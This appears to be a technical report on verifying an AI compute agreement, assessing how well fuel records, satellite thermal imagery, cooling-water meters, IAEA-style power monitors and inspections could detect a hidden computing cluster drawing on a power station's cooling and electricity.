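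Some gauges are beyond the host government's control. Chooz is on the Meuse just upstream of Belgium, and Cattenom is on the Moselle just upstream of Luxembourg and Germany. Those countries could measure the water after it crossed the border, though they would also need a trustworthy temperature reading from upstream of the plant.

A verifier can use the grid operator's meter readings to detect false export figures, as in the heat-balance example. Hourly data would be far more useful than monthly totals, because the verifier could match changes in output to changes in water temperature.

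**Fuel deliveries.** On Form EIA-923, larger fuel-burning plants report their purchases by supplier, with the quantity and heat content. For coal, they also report the mine and the means of transport. Supplying a 100 MW cluster would take 860 tonnes of coal a day, as calculated earlier, or an extra 10,000-tonne trainload every twelve days. To conceal the extra coal, the operator would need its figures to agree with those of the mine and the railway. Stockpiles can obscure a discrepancy for only a few months. If the station sends less electricity to the grid instead of burning more fuel, the fuel records look normal.

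These records are more independent in some countries than in others. In the United States, the mine, railway, power station and grid operator are often separate organisations, so falsifying the records would involve many people. In China, state-owned companies run the grid, the railways, most of the power stations and many of the mines. The French state also owns the power company EDF, although the nuclear regulator is formally independent.

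A state that controls all the current records still can't easily change old ones that others have copied. If an agreement looks likely, prospective verifiers should save as much plant data as they can before it takes effect. A government could still falsify all the later records, but the new figures would have to fit the plant's earlier temperatures, flows and efficiency. A sudden change in any of these that no recorded repair or new equipment explains would give the verifier a reason to ask for an inspection.

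## Could satellites or aircraft measure the added heat?

A verifier who doesn't trust a plant's records could try to measure its heat from above. Infrared cameras on satellites and aircraft can easily show that a power station is warming a lake or bay, but finding a hidden cluster requires measuring the heat precisely enough to detect an increase of perhaps 5 per cent, or about 100 MW at the example station. No published method comes close to that precision at a large plant running at full output. Images are more useful when the host plant has stopped, or when they show warm equipment that the plant wouldn't need.

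Most of the evidence comes from the Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina, which has worked for over two decades on measuring a plant's heat output from outside. The laboratory usually had the plants' cooperation and instruments on the ground, so its errors are probably smaller than a verifier's would be at an uncooperative site.

### Five nuclear plants seen from orbit

The US Department of Energy paid for a demonstration satellite, the Multispectral Thermal Imager (MTI), partly to learn what a sharp infrared camera could show about power station cooling. Each pixel covered 5 metres on the ground in visible light and 20 metres in thermal infrared. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* describes how a laboratory measured temperatures at five American nuclear plants while the satellite imaged them. Pilgrim discharged into the sea,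 Comanche Peak and H. B. Robinson into lakes, and Turkey Point into canals. Vogtle used natural-draft cooling towers, which are tall enough to draw air through without fans.

The images showed plumes clearly, including the drift towards Pilgrim's own intake, and a computer model of the currents reproduced these patterns.

Estimating megawatts from a map of surface temperatures is harder. An infrared camera records only the temperature of the water's surface, but the heat in a plume also depends on the depth and speed of the warm layer. The laboratory also calibrated the images with its own measurements of water temperature, and a verifier might have no thermometers in the water.

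Over about two years, the satellite collected 10 to 33 good images under clear skies, or one every three to ten weeks. Garrett concluded that continuous monitoring was not feasible by satellite or aircraft, and suggested using simulations to fill the gaps. That works for engineers who know how much heat their plant discharges. A verifier who doesn't know could run the simulation with several amounts of heat and see which best matched the next image, but would learn nothing new between images.

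### Heat from the pattern on a lake

One of the laboratory's methods doesn't need accurate temperatures. When a lake loses heat, water at the surface cools and sinks, and warmer water rises to replace it. In an infrared image, this appears as warm and cool patches. Experiments with a one-metre tank had shown that the faster the water loses heat, the stronger the contrast between the patches.

Garrett, Villa-Aleman and colleagues, in *Direct measurement of heat flux from cooling lake thermal imagery*, tested this on two cooling lakes. H. B. Robinson in South Carolina puts about 1,800 MW of heat into 9.2 square kilometres of water, and Comanche Peak in Texas puts about 4,500 MW into 13.3. The team compared the contrast in more than 1,000 images with the heat loss they calculated from weather and water temperatures, and fitted a straight line:

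heat loss = 2,320 × contrast − 68

Heat loss is in watts per square metre, and contrast is the standard deviation of the surface temperature in degrees Celsius. The line accounted for 70 per cent of the variation in heat loss (R² = 0.70). Wind had a large effect because it breaks up the larger patches. At Robinson, correcting for wind speed raised R² from 0.34 to 0.79. At Comanche Peak, which was windier, R² was 0.59 even after the correction.

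A 5 per cent addition at Robinson would be 90 MW, or about 10 watts per square metre across the lake. According to the fitted line, that would change the contrast by 0.004 °C. The measured heat losses ranged from about 200 to 1,400 watts per square metre. If that range covers about four standard deviations, an R² of 0.70 leaves a scatter of roughly 160 watts per square metre around the line, 16 times the added heat. Averaging 100 images would reduce the scatter to about 16 watts per square metre if their errors were independent. Some probably aren't, because natural films on the water also smooth out the pattern and may persist for a whole series of images.

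Even a perfect measurement of heat loss would include heat that didn't come from the plant. Robinson's 1,800 MW averages 196 watts per square metre, but unheated lakes also lose heat at night or after a cold front, and the verifier would have to subtract this natural loss.

These results also came from a camera on a 6-metre mast on a boat. The team took helicopter images too, and found that the contrast fades with height because each pixel averages over more of the pattern. By their formula, a camera 100 metres up records about 30 per cent of the contrast it would at 1 metre. A satellite with 20-metre pixels would almost certainly miss the pattern. The method therefore needs a boat or a low-flying aircraft, and a host that allows either one at its lake would probably also allow a flow meter.

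### Ice cover from the air

Ice is much easier to see from a distance. In the Midland simulations, the lake's average ice cover changes by a little under 4 percentage points for each 10 per cent change in the plant's heat, so adding 5 per cent more heat would reduce it by about 2 points.

A single image couldn't show a change that small, because ice cover varies too much from week to week. Garrett and colleagues list cover of 44 per cent on 10 February 2009, about 5 per cent on 16 February and 91 per cent on 24 February. The average over a winter is much more stable, and they consider it a fairly robust indicator of the plant's average power. Their best simulation accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in the measured cover.

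The remaining error is too large for us to detect a small cluster. Depending on the assumptions about snow and sky, the simulated average ranged from 4 points below the measured one to 6 points above it. If we treat 5 points as one standard deviation and apply the same alarm rule as in the heat-balance tests, the cover has to change by about 16 points to trigger an alarm. At Midland, a change that large takes roughly 45 per cent more heat, or about 160 MW on a load of 350 MW.

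The method also depends on cold weather and on a lake that doesn't already receive too much heat. In the simulations, tripling Midland's heat load reduced average ice cover to 6 per cent, which would leave hardly any ice to measure. Robinson receives about twice as much heat per square metre as Midland and has a much warmer climate.

### From a tower's exhaust temperature to its heat

American intelligence agencies have faced a similar problem with weapons programmes. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images, funded research on cooling towers because many suspected weapons sites use them and their heat indicates how much a site is producing. Aleman and Garrett (2015), in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*, note that towers at such sites often give off little heat for their size, and that operators run them for long periods with warm water circulating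 but the fans off. Little was known about how towers behave in that state, so the agency paid for measurements of the towers at Savannah River in 2004 and 2005.

The resulting model works out a tower's heat in six steps:

1. The analyst reads the temperature of the tower's throat, the opening around the fan, from an infrared image.
2. The software corrects that reading for the atmosphere, the plume, the fan blades and the viewing angle. The correction comes from simulations of 32,400 combinations of conditions.
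3. The analyst enters the weather, the tower's design and the flow of water. If the fans are on, the analyst also enters the flow of air. If they are off, the model calculates the airflow from buoyancy and wind.
4. The model assumes a temperature for the hot water entering the tower, then calculates how far the water cools and how warm and moist the air becomes.
5. If the calculated exhaust temperature doesn't match the corrected image, the model tries another water temperature until it does.
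6. It calculates the heat from the energy that the air has gained or the water has lost.

The flows in the third step are a weak point, because a camera can't measure how much water is circulating or how much air each fan moves. If the analyst overestimates the airflow by 5 per cent, the heat estimate will also be about 5 per cent too high.

When the satellite is more than about 45 degrees from directly overhead, the fan's housing typically hides the throat completely, so the model has to use the temperatures of the housing and the tower's deck instead. This makes the result much less certain. The same happens when the pixels are too large to separate the throat from its surroundings, as MTI's 20-metre thermal pixels were for a typical 10-metre fan.

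In tests on one Savannah River tower with its fans off, the water cooled by an average of 0.81 °C, and the model predicted 0.73 °C. Individual predictions were off by an average of 0.53 °C, about two-thirds of the average measured cooling. The model may be accurate enough to tell an idle site from a busy one, but not to detect a small increase in heat.

If the outside air has a wet-bulb temperature of 18 °C and the tower's exhaust leaves saturated at 30 °C, a hidden cluster that added 5 per cent more heat would warm the exhaust by about 0.45 °C at the same airflow. An error of 1 °C in the corrected image would therefore change the calculated heat by about 11 per cent. At the example station, a cluster would need to give off about 750 MW to be detected reliably despite an error of that size.

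Some evidence suggests that errors can be larger. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports six field studies of two natural-draft towers, using infrared cameras on the ground. Simulated plume temperatures agreed well with the infrared measurements for large plumes but were several degrees too low for small ones. One of the reactors was shutting down during the studies, and the images clearly showed its plume cooling as the power fell. However, shutting down a reactor removes nearly all the heat from its tower, a change almost 20 times as large as a 5 per cent addition.

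### Estimating heat from the size of a plume

A cooling tower's moist exhaust forms a white cloud when it meets cooler air. More heat produces a larger cloud, so an ordinary camera might be enough to estimate how much heat the tower releases. The Vogtle team tried this with camcorders at three angles. Their estimates of the cloud's volume were typically 20 to 30 per cent above the simulated volume, and one was twice the simulated volume.

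*Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images* (Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues, 2023) tested a more careful version at a gas-fired power station in the southeastern United States. Eight cameras surrounded a row of twelve fan-driven cooling cells. A neural network marked the plume in each photograph, and software removed every part of the surrounding space that at least one camera showed to be empty, then took what remained as the plume's volume. A second model raised the exhaust temperature until its simulated plume was the same size, and calculated the heat from that temperature.

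The result depends heavily on the weather because the droplets evaporate quickly in dry air. The 289 measured plumes ranged from 1,274 to 2,247,000 cubic metres, although the station's waste heat normally varies only between 400 and 700 MW. The most important factor is the difference between the air temperature and the dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense. An error of 1 °C in that difference changes the calculated heat by 17 per cent.

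Averaged over all the plumes, the method was off by 6 to 12 per cent, depending on which weather data the team used. With data from eleven airports, it gave an average of 343 MW when the tower was giving off 378 MW. Data from six urban or military airports gave 98 per cent of the true figure and data from five rural ones only 79 per cent, and the team didn't know why. A verifier without the true figure wouldn't know which airports to use.

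Single estimates were much worse, with an average error of 103 MW, whereas a 5 per cent addition to this tower would be only 19 MW. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024), a follow-up on the same 289 cases, reports an R² of 0.36 between individual estimates and the true heat, with errors of up to 118 per cent. The researchers suspected that the model mixed outside air into the plume at the wrong rate. Retuning the mixing settings with three algorithms and hundreds of thousands of runs made almost no difference, which suggests that the errors come from the weather data and the simplified physics instead.

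A neural network then raised R² above 0.95, including on held-out test cases. But it used data on how the tower was operating as well as on the weather and the plume, and it was trained on the true heat output of the same site. Nobody has shown that it works at a different tower. A verifier would have to get the training data from the host. If a cluster was already running and its heat was missing from the declared total, the network would learn to leave that heat out.

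Averaging many estimates is more promising. In the 2023 study, the average of 50 estimates was typically off by 4.5 per cent. A verifier could also compare the same tower before and after a suspected change, which removes constant errors, as the intercept test does. With 50 estimates from each period, the smallest detectable addition would be about 85 MW, or 23 per cent of this tower's heat, assuming that errors are independent and the host's own output is constant or known.

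Satellites can't yet collect images that quickly or from enough angles. MTI produced clear images so slowly that collecting 50 would take 3 to 10 years. Each plume estimate also needs several views at nearly the same moment, because the plume keeps changing. The Vogtle team thought MTI could estimate a plume's volume from two visible-light images and the plume's shadow, but only if the plume was large and stable. Cameras on the ground avoid most of these problems, but the verifier needs either permission to install them or nearby land with a clear view.

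### A shared outfall in the sea

Teague and colleagues calculated whether an infrared satellite would notice a cluster of 150 to 200 MW on the seabed, and concluded that it probably wouldn't in open coastal water. They assume that the heat mixes evenly into the current flowing past:

warming = heat ÷ (heat capacity × current speed × width × mixing depth)

This is the earlier formula for cooling water, with density and specific heat combined into heat capacity per unit volume, and the flow split into speed, width and depth. For a 200 MW cluster 100 metres wide, with its heat mixing through 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres per second limits the warming to 0.3 °C. This is at the low end of the natural variation in sea-surface temperature, estimated at 0.3 to 0.5 °C.

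The temperature rise is much larger in calm water. For 150 MW spread over a width of 300 metres in a lake moving at only 0.005 metres per second, they calculate a rise of 0.68 °C if the heat mixes through 35 metres of water, and about 2.4 °C if it stays in the top 10 metres.

Teague and colleagues' formula also applies to a power station's outfall, but their conclusion about visibility doesn't. Their cluster sits about 35 metres deep and covers 1.7 to 9 hectares. A power station releases its water in one place, often at the surface, where warm water tends to float. If 100 MW of heat stayed in the top 2 metres, with the same width and current, it would warm the water by 0.74 °C, more than the natural variation. They also cite a study that used satellites to follow the plume from South Korea's Younggwang nuclear plant (about 5,900 MW electric) as far as 100 kilometres from its outfall.

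At a shared outfall, a verifier would have to distinguish the cluster's heat from the host's. By the same formula, with the original width, depth and current, the example station's 2,090 MW would warm the water by 3.07 °C. Adding a 100 MW cluster would raise that to 3.22 °C. But if the current slowed from 0.17 to 0.16 metres per second, the station alone would warm the water by 3.27 °C. Tides routinely change coastal currents by more than that, so the verifier would need a current meter in the water to interpret the satellite's measurement.

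An estimate based on the excess warmth of the whole plume would depend less on the current. At the summer rate of 23 watts per square metre per degree used earlier for lakes, 2,090 MW would keep 91 square kilometres of water 1 °C warmer than its surroundings. However, the verifier has to know what the water temperature would have been without the station. An error of 0.1 °C in that temperature, over a plume of 100 square kilometres, would change the estimate by 230 MW. Wind also changes the rate at which the surface loses heat.

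### What current satellites offer

Today's civilian satellites can take sharp thermal images or accurate measurements of sea temperature, but not both at once. Teague and colleagues explain that accurate sea temperatures require two infrared channels, near 11 and 12 micrometres. The difference between the two readings shows how much infrared the water vapour in the air has absorbed. Sensors built to measure sea temperature this way have large pixels, so their images are less sharp.

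| Satellite | Thermal pixel | Wavelength | How often it can look | What it is suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-3 | About 1 km | Long-wave, including the 11 and 12 micrometre channels | Roughly daily | Sea temperature over wide areas |
| Landsat 8 | 100 m | Long-wave | Every 16 days | Large plumes and cooling lakes |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | Mid-wave, about 3.7–5 micrometres | On request, as its orbit allows | Individual buildings and machines |

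Clouds block all three. A Sentinel-3 pixel is also far wider than an outfall, so it averages the hottest water with the sea around it. The newest of these satellites, Sentinel-3C, went into orbit in September 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Avio launches pair of climate monitoring European spacecraft* (2026). It adds chances of a clear view but doesn't solve the pixel-size problem.

HotSat-2 belongs to SatVu, a British company that sells thermal images. SatNews (2026) reports that the satellite began commercial service in June 2026 and can record clips of up to 60 seconds, by day or night. About three of its 3.5-metre pixels would fit across the throat of a 10-metre cooling fan. This is a big improvement on MTI for the tower method, though the flows of air and water would still be unknown.

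SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026) presents a night image of the Gorgon gas liquefaction plant in Australia as showing it at 50 per cent of capacity, and another of India's Jamnagar refinery as showing it below full capacity. The company gives no margin of error for either. It also imaged a refinery in Cuba on 25 April 2026, two days before the government announced that the refinery was producing fuel. That is better evidence, because anyone could check the public event that followed. But the image only had to show that the refinery had started up, which doesn't establish whether the camera could detect 5 per cent more heat at a refinery already running.

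An earlier SatVu image, of a bitcoin-mining site in Rockdale, Texas, is more relevant to hidden computing. It shows warm chillers and transformers, and SatVu (2025) says that it reveals which parts of the site are active. The image was probably about two years old when SatVu released it in December 2025 and described it as near-real-time, though its age doesn't affect what the camera could detect. The European Space Agency's *About HotSat-1* says that SatVu's first satellite stopped operating in December 2023, and the second didn't launch until March 2026.

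Images like the one of Rockdale could help even if they can't measure a plant's total heat. A cluster that uses the host's cooling water may have no chillers of its own, but it still needs transformers, which give off heat. A row of warm transformers beside a supposed warehouse at a power station would be a good reason to inspect the building. At a refinery or smelter, which has many transformers anyway, the same image would be much weaker evidence.

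Thermal images may soon become more frequent. SatNews reports that SatVu planned to launch HotSat-3 in 2026 and to have ten or more satellites within two to three years, which could make up to 20 observations a day of important sites. Faleti (2026), in *Hydrosat Advances Sovereign Thermal Imaging Offering with Complementary Nyktòs and Osiris Programs*, describes another company's plans for high-resolution thermal satellites. If these plans succeed, a verifier could average many more readings, but averaging would not remove constant errors, such as a wrong figure for a fan's airflow.

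### Visible images and Climate TRACE

Ordinary satellite photographs don't record heat, but analysts can use them to count the equipment that removes it. The Federation of American Scientists describes how Epoch AI estimated the power of xAI's original Colossus data centre in Memphis from the number and type of its coolers. The estimate was about 200 to 500 MW, when the site's published expected capacity was 300 MW. This method would miss a cluster that used spare capacity in a host's existing cooling towers. If the host built new towers for the cluster, the construction would be visible, and the Federation thinks these images track construction best.

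Aircraft can do this too. In spring 2025, photographs from a chartered flight showed 35 gas turbines at Colossus, although the available permits covered only 15. Extra generators at a power station could similarly suggest that it was supplying an undeclared load.

Climate TRACE covers far more plants than any of these projects. For some power stations, its analysts use software to detect from satellite images whether a plant is running, partly from the vapour plumes of its cooling towers and chimneys. They combine this with the plant's size and fuel to estimate its emissions. Lancellotti and colleagues say the public dataset is updated monthly, with a lag of about two months.

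These estimates would be a poor test for a hidden cluster because they infer how much a plant is running rather than measure the heat in its plume. A cluster would raise them only if the station burned extra fuel, and even then, the average error described earlier is as large as the emissions from powering 150 MW of computers. The data could still help a verifier spot a plant that seemed to be running while its operator reported an outage.

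### Looking when the host is off

A reported outage is the best time to use a satellite, because a cluster that is still running gives off most of the site's heat. The verifier only needs to see whether the plant is much warmer than it should be, rather than measure a small difference between two large amounts of heat. A vapour plume over the towers of a stopped single-reactor station, or a patch of much warmer water at its outfall, would need an explanation.

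Clouds could prevent satellites from getting a clear image during an outage. If clear images came at random and as often as they did for MTI, the chance of at least one during a typical 36-day refuelling outage would be between 39 and 81 per cent. Even a clear image might not reveal the cluster, because strong currents could dilute its warm water and dry air could make its plume disappear. The operator could also switch the cluster off for the outage. But outages are public in many countries, so a verifier could book commercial satellites for those weeks, and schedule flights if the agreement allowed them.

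### The smallest addition each method could detect

In the table, as in the heat-balance tests, a change must reach 3.3 standard deviations to trigger an alarm. The results in the last column are all calculated, and they are rough because few of the studies tried to detect a change in heat at a plant that was already running. Except where noted, they assume the verifier knows how much heat the host itself should give off.

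| Method | Measured error | Smallest plausible detectable addition |
|---|---|---|
| Surface pattern on a cooling lake, from a boat | R² of 0.70, or roughly 160 watts per square metre for one image (estimated) | One image: more than Robinson's whole 1,800 MW. 100 independent images: about 500 MW |
| Average ice cover over a winter, Midland | Simulations 4 points too low to 6 points too high | About 160 MW on a load of 350 MW |
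| Exhaust temperature of cooling towers | No published error for the whole method; 1 °C assumed | About 750 MW at the example station |
| Volume of a tower's plume, one estimate | 103 MW on average | About 425 MW, more than the tower's average of 378 MW |
| Volume of a tower's plume, average of 289 estimates | 6–12% | About 75–150 MW on 378 MW |
| Warming of the sea near an outfall | Natural variation of at least 0.3 °C | About 670 MW with 10 metres of mixing, if the current is known exactly |
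| Climate TRACE emissions estimates | 1.25 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on average | About 500 MW at a coal-fired station, and only if it burns extra fuel |
| SatVu's 3.5-metre thermal images | None published | Unknown |

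## What could inspectors measure and look for on site?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that checks whether countries keep nuclear material out of weapons, calculates the heat output of some research reactors from the flow and temperature of their cooling water. It does this to estimate how much plutonium the reactors could make. A verifier could use the same kinds of sensors and arithmetic at a host plant.

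### The Agency's power monitors

A research reactor supplies neutrons for experiments instead of generating electricity. Those neutrons can also turn uranium into plutonium, and a more powerful reactor can make more of it. *Safeguards at research reactors*, a 1996 article by Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm, cites studies that found a reactor below about 25 MW thermal can't produce 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses 8 kilograms as its benchmark because a country might be able to build a bomb with that much. About ten research reactors under the agency's safeguards ran above 25 MW at the time.

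An operator could run a research reactor harder or longer than declared, so the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants its own record of the reactor's power output. Its power monitor measures the temperature and flow of the water in the primary cooling loop, which carries heat out of the reactor's core. *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors* (Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon, 2016) reports that the IAEA uses its own thermocouples (electrical thermometers) and acoustic flow meters at a limited number of high-power reactors.

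The calculation is the one used throughout for cooling water, and Fishman (2024) describes it for the 5 MW McMaster reactor in Canada. A 25 MW reactor that warms its water by 10 °C needs a flow of 0.6 cubic metres per second. The Agency's monitor also adds up the heat over time, and inspectors compare the total with the operator's declaration.

The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* gives no margin of error for the power monitor, though it gives one for a plutonium counter (under 0.85 per cent). Reid and colleagues say only that such measurements have had "some success" and that more investment could improve them. The Agency can tolerate fairly large errors. If it takes at least 25 MW to make 8 kilograms of plutonium in a year, each megawatt makes at most 0.32 kilograms, so an error of 10 per cent at a 50 MW reactor would hide at most 1.6 kilograms a year. The monitors show that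 inspectors can run this kind of equipment in someone else's plant for years, but not that it could detect 5 per cent more heat at a large power station.

The Agency puts tamper-evident seals on the monitor's cabinet. One of its electronic seals sends a pulse of light through a loop of optical fibre about eight times a second and records when anyone opens the loop. If someone breaks into the seal's housing, the seal erases its encryption keys, so nobody can use it to send false messages. Equipment at many sites sends encrypted data to the Agency's headquarters in Vienna, along with a nightly report on its condition. By 2010, 93 unattended radiation monitors and 140 camera systems were sending data this way. The IAEA Bulletin's *Verifying the Research* (2019) describes the power monitor as another candidate for remote monitoring, which would let inspectors adjust how often they visit.

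Observers can learn much less about a reactor without access to the site. North Korea's 5 MW reactor has no such monitor, and Hiroshima for Peace reports that observers have relied partly on its discharge of cooling water to infer when it was running. Reid and colleagues expect satellite images of research reactors to show little more than whether a reactor is on or off.

### Installing the sensors at a host plant

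At the example power station, the verifier would need thermometers at the four positions compared earlier, from the intake to the outfall, and wherever a side branch rejoins the main flow. Each position on a large pipe needs several thermometers, as at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, because the water temperature varies across the pipe. The verifier would also need flow meters on the main pipes and on each branch. A station with cooling towers also needs meters on its make-up water and its purge.

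The verifier should own these sensors and record their readings before they reach the plant's computer, because TEPCO's engineers altered temperature readings in software. Sealed electricity meters at the generator, on the station's own equipment and at the site boundary would help account for the difference between the electricity generated and the electricity exported.

Clamp-on ultrasonic meters are convenient because nobody has to cut into a pipe, but the example station's main pipes may not have the 12 to 75 metres of straight run they need. Dye dilution avoids that problem, as long as the engineer takes the samples far enough downstream for the dye to have mixed fully:

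flow = injection rate × dilution factor

If one millilitre of dye solution enters the water each second and the samples are 50 million times weaker than the solution, the flow is 50 cubic metres per second.

Dye can also reveal water that joins the flow through a connection not shown on the drawings. The engineer injects the dye before the condenser and samples the water at the condenser outlet and the outfall. If the dye is weaker at the outfall, extra water has entered between those two points. A 100 MW cluster with its own supply of 2.4 cubic metres per second would dilute the dye by about 5 per cent. If the comparison is accurate to 1.5 per cent, that dilution would just trigger the alarm rule used for the heat balance.

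#### How long a test should run

A single reading at constant output takes little time, because water moving at 2.5 metres per second travels a kilometre in under seven minutes and a once-through system settles quickly after a change. An engineer might need a day to calibrate the flow meters and a month of daily readings to average out random errors. The intercept test requires readings at several different outputs, so it lasts until the plant has run at each of them, which could take days at a French reactor and over a year at an American one.

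A longer test also forces a violator to give up more computing to evade it. A violator who switched a cluster off for an announced one-week test would lose only 2 per cent of a year's computing. A violator cannot wait out permanent sensors, so the verifier should use short tests mainly to calibrate them.

### Why a meter on a small pipe finds more

The error in a heat measurement grows with the amount of water and heat the pipe carries. A 0.2 °C error in the temperature rise changes the result by 42 MW at a flow of 50 cubic metres per second, but by only 4.2 MW at 5 cubic metres per second. A 5 per cent error in the flow changes the result by 105 MW if the water carries 2,090 MW of heat, but by only 1 MW if it carries 20 MW.

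The table compares three measuring positions at the example station, assuming the same instruments at each, accurate to 5 per cent in flow and 0.2 °C in temperature rise. All the results are calculated. The middle row assumes that the station's auxiliary equipment normally gives off 20 MW and that the verifier knows this to within 3 MW. The last row is for a pipe just large enough to carry away 10 MW with a 10 °C rise.

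| Where the meters are | Flow (m³/s) | Normal heat | Smallest detectable cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outfall | 50 | 2,090 MW thermal | About 375 MW |
| Auxiliary cooling branch | 5 | 20 MW thermal | About 17 MW |
| Pipe that should carry no heat | 0.24 | 0 | Under 1 MW |

The Agency's experience also applies best here. A 25 MW research reactor gives off as much heat as 12,500 to 25,000 H100-equivalents, so a branch serving a cluster of that size resembles a research reactor's cooling loop much more closely than a power station's outfall does.

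Smaller pipes are easier to measure, too. The 0.24 cubic metres per second in the last row would fit through a pipe about 35 centimetres across at a speed of 2.5 metres per second. A clamp-on meter would need roughly 2 to 10 metres of straight pipe, and an inspector could carry the same meter from pipe to pipe.

Inspectors can only meter the branches they have found. In principle, they could check for missing branches by comparing the flow of water entering the site with the total flow in all the known pipes. But a 2 per cent error in measuring the example station's flow is 1 cubic metre per second, enough to carry away 42 MW with a 10 °C rise. Inspectors therefore have to walk along the pipes and check them against the drawings.

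### What to look for besides heat

A cluster's equipment stays in place when its computers are off or when measurement errors hide their heat. Inspectors could look for several kinds.

**Pipes and heat exchangers.** A liquid-cooled cluster needs supply and return pipes, pumps and a heat exchanger. Reid and colleagues point out that the capacity of a research reactor's heat exchangers can show whether it could run above its declared power. Similarly, if the auxiliary equipment gives off 20 MW but its heat exchangers can handle 120 MW, the operator should explain what the other 100 MW is for. Engineers install spares, so the verifier should ask which machine each exchanger serves before drawing conclusions from the total.

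**Transformers and cables.** Delivering 10 MW at 11,000 volts takes about 525 amperes, which a few ordinary cables can carry. At 400 volts it takes more than 14,000 amperes, which is impractical to carry very far, so the last transformers or power converters have to be close to the computers. A 10 MW hall would need at least four transformers of 2.5 MW each. Power stations have many transformers, but an inspector can follow the cables from each one to the pumps, fans or other machines it supplies. A group of transformers supplying a building with no large machines is much stronger evidence of a hidden cluster than a high total transformer capacity across the site.

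**Fibre-optic links** are weaker evidence, because power stations use fibre for control and communication with the grid, and a cluster that trains a model by itself may need only a modest outside connection. A large new link would be more informative if the verifier suspected that one training run was spread over several sites. The dense network cabling between servers would be hard to mistake for anything else, but an inspector would have to be inside the computer hall to see it.

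Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would take up 2,000 square metres, which would fit in a warehouse or a disused workshop. Inspectors could compare floor plans with the actual rooms and look for buildings with far more cooling or electricity supply than their stated purpose requires.

Inspectors could also interview the plant's workers. Baker and colleagues think interviews could expose inconsistencies between staff accounts, though this depends on how well accomplices can lie. At a host plant, an inspector could ask a maintenance engineer what a particular pump cools, then ask a control room operator what happens when that pump stops.

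### Design checks

Countries already give the Agency design information about their nuclear plants, and inspectors verify it on site. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm say that the Agency re-examines this information at least once a year. Changes that matter for safeguards need a new check, and Reid and colleagues say these include an increase in a reactor's ability to remove heat. At a host plant, the equivalent changes would be a new heat exchanger, cooling tower or large electrical supply.

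Some countries have omitted hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle radioactive material, from their answers to the Agency's design questionnaires. They argued that the rooms weren't meant for processing nuclear material. Reid and colleagues write that inspectors may have no access to such rooms in countries that haven't accepted the Additional Protocol, which gives the Agency wider rights. An operator could similarly leave a computer hall off a power station's plans, arguing that it has nothing to do with generating electricity. The rules for host plants should therefore cover every building, pipe and large electrical load on the site, whatever its stated purpose.

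Power monitoring alone would miss activity like Libya's secret plutonium work. Milojevich, Creasy and Martinson report in *Enhancing Research Reactor Safeguards Through the Use of Mailbox Declarations* that between 1984 and 1990 Libya irradiated several dozen small uranium targets at its 10 MW Tajura reactor and separated plutonium from at least two. The full extent of Libya's nuclear programme didn't become known until 2003. The targets contained only grams of uranium, so measuring heat would have been little use, and inspectors would have needed to know what was happening in the building.

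Measuring equipment is easier to accommodate in new plants. An IAEA guide for reactor designers recommends leaving access to pipes for inspection, and planning routes for the Agency's cables so that nobody has to drill through the containment building later. Designers of new power stations could likewise include a straight section of pipe for a flow meter and fittings for sealed thermometers.

### Routine, unannounced and challenge inspections

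A routine inspection follows an agreed schedule and doesn't require suspicion. The operator learns of an unannounced inspection only when the inspectors arrive. A challenge inspection responds to a suspicion about a particular site, which may be undeclared.

Unannounced visits can support conclusions about the days when inspectors weren't there. Zuccaro-Labellarte and Fagerholm explain that if inspectors could have arrived on any day and find nothing, there is some probability that nothing happened since the last visit either. If a cluster runs for 100 days of the year, one visit on a random day has a 27 per cent chance of falling within the run, and four visits have a 72 per cent chance of at least one doing so. Inspectors have a better chance of finding the equipment than of arriving while it is running, because a violator can switch off servers in moments but would need far longer to remove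 them along with their pipes and transformers. However, inspectors need the right to enter the building immediately, and the host country has to issue visas in advance or let them in without visas.

The AI proposals say more about when to inspect than about how to search a power station. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for challenge inspections. Wasil and colleagues class inspections among the methods that need the consent of the country under suspicion. Baker and colleagues rely mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence to find hidden data centres. For ambiguous evidence, they suggest a series of increasingly costly steps:

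1. Ask for an explanation.
2. Carry out a focused investigation.
3. Demand more intrusive verification in a narrow area.
4. Demand a temporary pause in the use of particular clusters.
5. Impose partial penalties.

An agreement could also treat a refusal to cooperate as a violation in itself. This seems essential for host plants, because a state that could refuse inspectors entry without consequences would have little reason to fear a suspicious temperature record.

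### Secrecy

Power companies have reasons to object to permanent meters. Live data on a station's output and breakdowns could help traders and competitors, and a map of its cables and pumps could help a saboteur. Some stations also supply military bases. The Agency deals with similar concerns by generally not sharing detailed data from its equipment with individual countries.

Baker and colleagues suggest testing AI models with programs that report only a pass or a fail, so that the verifier learns little else. An AI agreement could apply the same idea to a power station's heat balance. A sealed computer would keep the hourly readings on site and send an alarm only if the residual passed an agreed limit. Both sides would have to inspect the computer beforehand, and the verifier would need access to the stored readings after an alarm. This wouldn't work well at a refinery, where so many ordinary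 changes affect the heat.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to searching buildings. Operators can cover screens and documents to protect production data while inspectors follow the pipes. But a room that the host declares off limits for military reasons could contain the computers. Inspectors could still meter the pipes and cables entering the room to put an upper bound on the computing inside.

### Choosing which sites to inspect

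The Agency applied safeguards at around 150 research-reactor facilities in 2018. Harris and Diehl's list of American steam power stations has 1,122 entries, more than seven times as many, and refineries and sites in other countries would add to that. The Agency also has the least experience in the countries where an AI agreement would matter most. Reid and colleagues count more than 125 research reactors and similar installations outside the Agency's routine coverage, in seven countries that include the United States and China.

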